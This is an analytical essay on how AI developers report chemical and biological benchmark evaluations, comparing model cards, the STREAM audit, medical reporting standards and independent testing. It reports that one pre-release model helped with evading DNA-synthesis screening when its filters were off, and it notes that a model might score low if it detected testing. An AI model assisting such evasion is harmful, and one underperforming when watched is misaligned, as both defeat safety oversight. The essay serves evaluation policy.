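In October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which audits model reports against the STREAM standard. It covers OpenAI's report on o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). The companies could not have been following STREAM, because it was published in August 2025, after all three reports. The audit therefore provides a baseline for measuring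 later progress, but it can't show whether the standard works.

The three reports were also among the best available. Reed and his co-authors considered only companies that had promised to test for ChemBio risk and had published enough about a leading model to grade. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or very little about ChemBio tests.

For each criterion, the analysts recorded the best grade that any test in any report earned. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full, and for eight of those, at least one met it in full. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

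Reports met far fewer criteria on single tests than in this combined best. The table shows the test on which each report met the most criteria, including those met only in part.

| Report | Best-reported test | Applicable criteria met at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, written answers | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, four tasks | 11 of 23 | 48% |
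| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT, and WMDP (a public test of weapons-related knowledge) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

A developer that matched the best reporting on each criterion would have met 16 of 23 criteria, or 70%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from details that at least one competitor had already published. Reporting also varied within OpenAI's report, which met 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats.

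The grades deserve some caution. All three analysts helped write STREAM, so they may have been more inclined to consider its criteria important. The team was short of time, so only one analyst, instead of the usual two, did the first grading of the Gemini report, which scored lowest. All three reviewed it before settling the grades. The paper's main text doesn't give the rate at which the two analysts agreed before discussing their grades, although developers should report that figure under STREAM when people grade a test. The gap between OpenAI's 55% and Anthropic's 48% is too small to rank one above the other. Google DeepMind's 26% is far enough behind that stricter or looser grading probably doesn't explain it.

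A more complete report isn't always easier to compare with others. Google DeepMind gave the fewest details, but readers could cautiously compare its VCT score with OpenAI's. Anthropic's report was fuller, but its score came from the harder format and was on a different scale. STREAM would have helped readers notice this mismatch but would not have removed it.

### Companies that reported nothing

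In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, compared seven companies and described how much detail each gave about its biological and chemical tests.

| Company and model | Level of detail | Numerical results? | Pages on these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | High | Yes | 16 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Moderate | Yes | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | Yes | 3 |
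| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Minimal | No | About 1, shared with other risks |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No tests reported | No | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No tests reported | No | 0 |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | No tests reported | No | 0 |

The widest gap was between the companies that published results and the four that published no numbers. A standard for reporting tests doesn't help a reader compare Claude with DeepSeek R1 if DeepSeek reports no test. For these four companies, a legal duty to report would matter more than better criteria.

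Longer documents were also not reliably more complete. Anthropic used four times as many pages as OpenAI, partly because it ran more than twice as many tests, but the best-reported test in each document met 11 criteria.

The two assessments differ on Google DeepMind's report. The institute credited it with human baselines, in brackets, while the audit found that it compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. This may be because the institute cited a preview version of the model card and the audit used a later one. That explanation is hard to check because a label such as "moderate" doesn't tell readers which details the institute found.

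xAI's position changed within two months. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, gives scores on three public benchmarks, with chemistry separate from biology. It appeared a month after STREAM but doesn't cite it, and it lacks much of what STREAM asks for, including a human baseline and any margin of error. The company had gone from publishing nothing to publishing numbers that are hard to interpret, which is still progress.

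### What the newer reports contain

The next table compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have disclosed since the spring 2025 reports that the audit examined. It is based on an informal reading, not STREAM scoring, and no second analyst has checked it. The OpenAI and Anthropic columns draw on several cards from September to November 2026, while the xAI column describes the older Grok 4 Fast card.

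| Detail | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in common | Virology troubleshooting, AAV prediction | Virology troubleshooting, AAV prediction | Virology troubleshooting, text questions only |
| Examples of other tests | TroubleshootingBench, simulated laboratory work | RNA design, team planning exercises | WMDP, BioLP-Bench |
| Chemistry | Covered by the verdict, but the main tests are biological | Expert panels | Separate multiple-choice score |
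| Human comparison | Experts, for the tests of the High threshold | Experts, for several tests | None |
| Examples of setup details | Labelled examples and web search for AAV | Time and token limits for RNA design | Safeguards removed; near-final version |
| Scores that would cause concern | Stated for most tests | "Notable" scores for automated tests | None |

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) names eight biological and chemical tests, two of which, AAV prediction and virology troubleshooting, also appear in Anthropic's September card. For AAV prediction, the companies give their models different help and use different scoring formulas, so readers can sensibly compare the companies' own figures only on virology troubleshooting.

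Results on that test have become more comparable since 2025. OpenAI used the single-answer format for o3, but its recent cards use the multiple-response format, as Anthropic's do. SecureBio had published a recommended format in the meantime, which probably helped more than any general reporting standard could have.

Scores are hard to compare when a company departs from the usual version of a test, as xAI did with Grok 4 Fast. xAI reported 54.5% on the VCT in September 2025. Seven months later, SecureBio recorded 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and called it the highest score of any model it had tested. Grok 4 Fast is a small, cheap model and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's flagship, so the gap probably reflects differences in the test rather than in virology knowledge. xAI left out the questions with images and may have used an easier answer format, which its card doesn't specify but could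 have in one sentence.

#### More private tests

Many public tests are now too easy for the strongest models, so developers are replacing those tests with their own. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, an internal test in which a model invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately. The test addresses the concern behind the Critical threshold, that a model could contribute original ideas to an expert, more directly than a multiple-choice quiz does. But nobody outside OpenAI can run it on Claude or Gemini to compare results.

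Better tests can make developers' results harder to compare, at least for a while. In spring 2025, all three companies in the audit used some version of the VCT and some part of LAB-Bench. Now, few of the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on most have a counterpart at the other company.

Developers now describe the new tests in fairly specific terms. OpenAI explains that in Bio-Probe, which tests how well a model predicts experimental results, the model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Readers can tell from this what kind of thinking the test requires, which was the main detail missing from Anthropic's 2025 account of its 33 weapons questions.

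#### Chemistry is still an afterthought

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both new models reach the High threshold for "Biological and Chemical" capabilities. But in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the headings for the tests behind the High and Critical decisions refer only to biological capabilities.

Anthropic's September card lists an automated test of organic chemistry, but in the chapter on useful scientific abilities, where the company reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks. The automated tests in the chapter on weapons risk are all biological. A developer may have good reasons not to treat general skill in organic chemistry as a sign of danger. But if the developer already has the score, it could repeat the score in the risk chapter and explain how much it shows about the risk.

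xAI's 77.5% on the chemistry part of WMDP is the only separate chemistry score in the table. Without an expert score next to it, readers can't tell whether it is high. Nobody can use the three companies' published benchmarks to say whose model would be most helpful to someone making a chemical weapon.

#### Gaps that have started to close

The 2025 audit noted that OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for deciding when a model might have reached a danger level, and suggested sharing them more publicly. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the thresholds for each of the main tests. Readers can now see that a model passed three of four thresholds, but they can't always see how many it would have to pass for OpenAI to change its verdict.

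Anthropic has become more open about elicitation, for example by publishing the limits for its RNA task. In its November card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz, it also admits that teams in a planning exercise had "significant operational issues" with products and tools. These problems could make the model look less helpful than it is, so readers should treat the results as a low estimate.

The same exercise had no specified result that would have changed the verdict. It had two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. In the first, 13 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the second, 14 thought so. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have put the model over Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Nothing in the quoted results suggests that the decision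 would have been different if all 16 had said so.

Google DeepMind better explains the reasoning behind its threat model. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, an older model than Gemini 4, the company says it chose its attack scenarios using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgment. It also warns that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is little historical data. This warning is useful, but readers still couldn't compare the estimates with another company's.

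Reed and his co-authors had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and the changes above fit that. But they don't show that STREAM was responsible, because companies also faced new laws, closer outside scrutiny and models that were harder to call safe. Repeating the audit on the late-2026 cards would at least measure the change, and with three reports and three analysts it would not be a large project.

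### What happened in medicine and machine learning

Medical researchers have used reporting standards for much longer. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist of what authors should include when they report a randomized trial. Many journals endorse it. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Lucy Turner, Larissa Shamseer and colleagues pooled 50 evaluations of CONSORT's effect, covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

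The largest difference was in how often trial reports properly described allocation concealment, the steps that stop staff from knowing which group the next patient will join. In endorsing journals, 45% of reports did so, compared with 22% in other journals. The pooled ratio was 1.81 (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

This is a worthwhile improvement if CONSORT caused it, but few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between the journals, and careful journals may be more likely to endorse a checklist. Even in the endorsing journals, more than half of the trials left out a detail named in the checklist.

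A randomized trial of ARRIVE, a similar guideline for animal research, was more discouraging. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* to two groups, and the journal required a completed ARRIVE checklist for one of them. No accepted paper in either group complied fully, and the checklist clearly improved reporting on only one item, how researchers housed and cared for the animals.

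Machine-learning researchers had more success with code sharing, which anyone can check. In 2019 the NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to share their code. Pineau and colleagues (2021) found that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. Because the policy and the checklist were introduced together, the increase can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

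For ChemBio reports, as in medicine, asking for details seems to be much less effective than checking them. A medical journal can at least refuse to publish a paper, whereas AI developers publish their own model reports. If nobody grades those reports, a standard like STREAM will probably improve them unevenly at best.

Complete reports are of limited use for comparisons if every study measures something different, and reporting standards such as CONSORT and STREAM can't solve that problem. Medical researchers have dealt with it separately by agreeing on core outcome sets, short lists of results that every trial of a given condition should report. The equivalent here would be a few ChemBio tests that every developer ran in the same format, in addition to its own.

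### Objections to reporting standards

The ARRIVE trial supports the complaint that standards turn into box-ticking. STREAM's designers tried to prevent this by asking for specifics. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI names its benchmarks, gives scores, states that it removed safeguards and says it tested a near-final version. The card would do well against a list of topics, but a grader using STREAM would also look for the number of questions, the answer format and the uncertainty, and would find none of them. Specific criteria make such gaps easier to see, but someone still has to grade the report against them.

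Developers can also object that reporting is a burden, especially now that they release models so often. Anthropic published cards for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks apart, on 1 September and 9 November 2026. The writing shouldn't be the problem, because many of the details that the audit found missing, such as expert scores and the number of questions, were already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Most of a test's setup also stays the same between releases, so a developer could reuse the text and mark what had changed.

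The main cost of a complete report is doing the work it describes. A company can't report how well its autograder agrees with experts unless it has paid experts to grade some answers. For a leading company, this expense is small compared with the cost of training a model, and the check makes the company's own decisions more reliable. Smaller developers have a stronger case for using other people's baselines and disclosing that they did.

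A more serious objection is that a developer can write an excellent report about a bad test, and sometimes only a new test can show whether a flaw matters. SecureBio, for example, has written a second version of the VCT that is harder to pass with shortcuts. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on both versions. This suggests that shortcuts contributed little to its original score, although the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

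A reporting standard could push companies towards easy public tests. STREAM calls for less information about an unchanged public benchmark than about a private one, so a company could get good grades with less work by running only public tests. xAI and Google DeepMind both reported WMDP results in 2025, and Grok 4 Fast scored 85.2% on WMDP's biology questions, which leaves little room to distinguish stronger models.

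OpenAI and Anthropic have moved towards harder tests of their own. For the leading companies, using different tests is now a bigger obstacle to comparison than relying on easy ones. Sharing a few easy tests would do little harm as long as nobody treated them as sufficient, and it would still show which of the less advanced models had caught up.

### One group testing every model

Alternatively, one outside group could run the same tests on every company's models. SecureBio comes closest to this in biology. It keeps a public dashboard of results, and its report on GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the approach.

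SecureBio tested several versions of the model with different safeguards. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), four of them scored about 59% to 62%, near Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of SecureBio's chart and far above the experts' average. All the scores exclude refused questions, so readers don't have to work out how each company counted refusals.

The chart is also a rough check on the developers' own figures. For GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, OpenAI reported scores of 55.78% to 63.11% on its virology test, depending on how refusals were treated. SecureBio's score was 57.8%. The results agree about as well as separate runs can be expected to, which makes OpenAI's reporting on this test more credible.

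It also shows that a small gap between scores means little. GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but the four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, which shared one underlying model, differed from each other by about as much. If the two scores had come from different companies, many readers would have taken the gap as a sign that one model was more dangerous.

On other tests, the new model did slightly better on questions about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and rare expert knowledge. SecureBio concluded that there had been no distinct jump in ability. Mowshowitz read OpenAI's own results similarly, as a slight fall on the tests for the High threshold and a small net gain on those for Critical. Agreement between a developer's tests and an outsider's is stronger evidence than either alone, though both sets of scores could be too low if the model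 detected that it was being tested.

Running the same test on successive models also exposed a weakness in the safeguards. With OpenAI's filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in SecureBio's test about evading DNA-synthesis screening, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion, so the advice might still have been useful to an attacker. The full system, with filters on, refused every request throughout, so a report covering only that system would have shown no change. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without filters.

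Outside testers can also download open-weight models and test them without the developer's cooperation. DeepSeek and Zhipu had reported no biological tests by July 2025. SecureBio has since published refusal rates for models from both, using the same prompts it uses to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

#### What common testing can't replace

Outside groups can still test a closed model before release only if its developer agrees. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The 18 days, compared with eight for GPT-5.5, were still too few for a laboratory study with novices. SecureBio's public summary came out on 2 December, so most readers had only OpenAI's account for the first two weeks after the launch.

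Asking every model the same questions doesn't guarantee equal effort to get the best performance from each. OpenAI suggested ways to do this for its model, and if another company offered no suggestions, its model might score lower for that reason alone. An outside tester should therefore state what help each developer gave.

Relying on one group also means that a single mistake, such as an error in the VCT's answer key, would affect every model on the chart. The ranking might not change, because all the models would lose points on the same questions, but the comparison with human experts would be wrong. Two groups with separate tests would be safer, as long as each tested every company's models.

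Even small changes by the tester can confuse readers. SecureBio's latest chart gives the expert average as 21.6%, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use 22.1%. The difference is too small to matter here, and a slightly different set of questions may explain it. But it shows why outside testers need a reporting standard too, and have to report versions, formats and refusals as carefully as developers do.

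Outsiders can't use SecureBio's scores to explain a developer's decision. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below its threshold for novel weapons mainly because experts found the model's ideas unoriginal and its judgment poor. SecureBio's scores don't measure those qualities in the same way, and a higher score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) wouldn't overturn Anthropic's decision. OpenAI withheld the specific findings of the two pandemic scientists who tested GPT-6.2 Astra because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas. Unless an independent body sees those findings, outsiders have to rely on the one verdict that OpenAI chose to quote.
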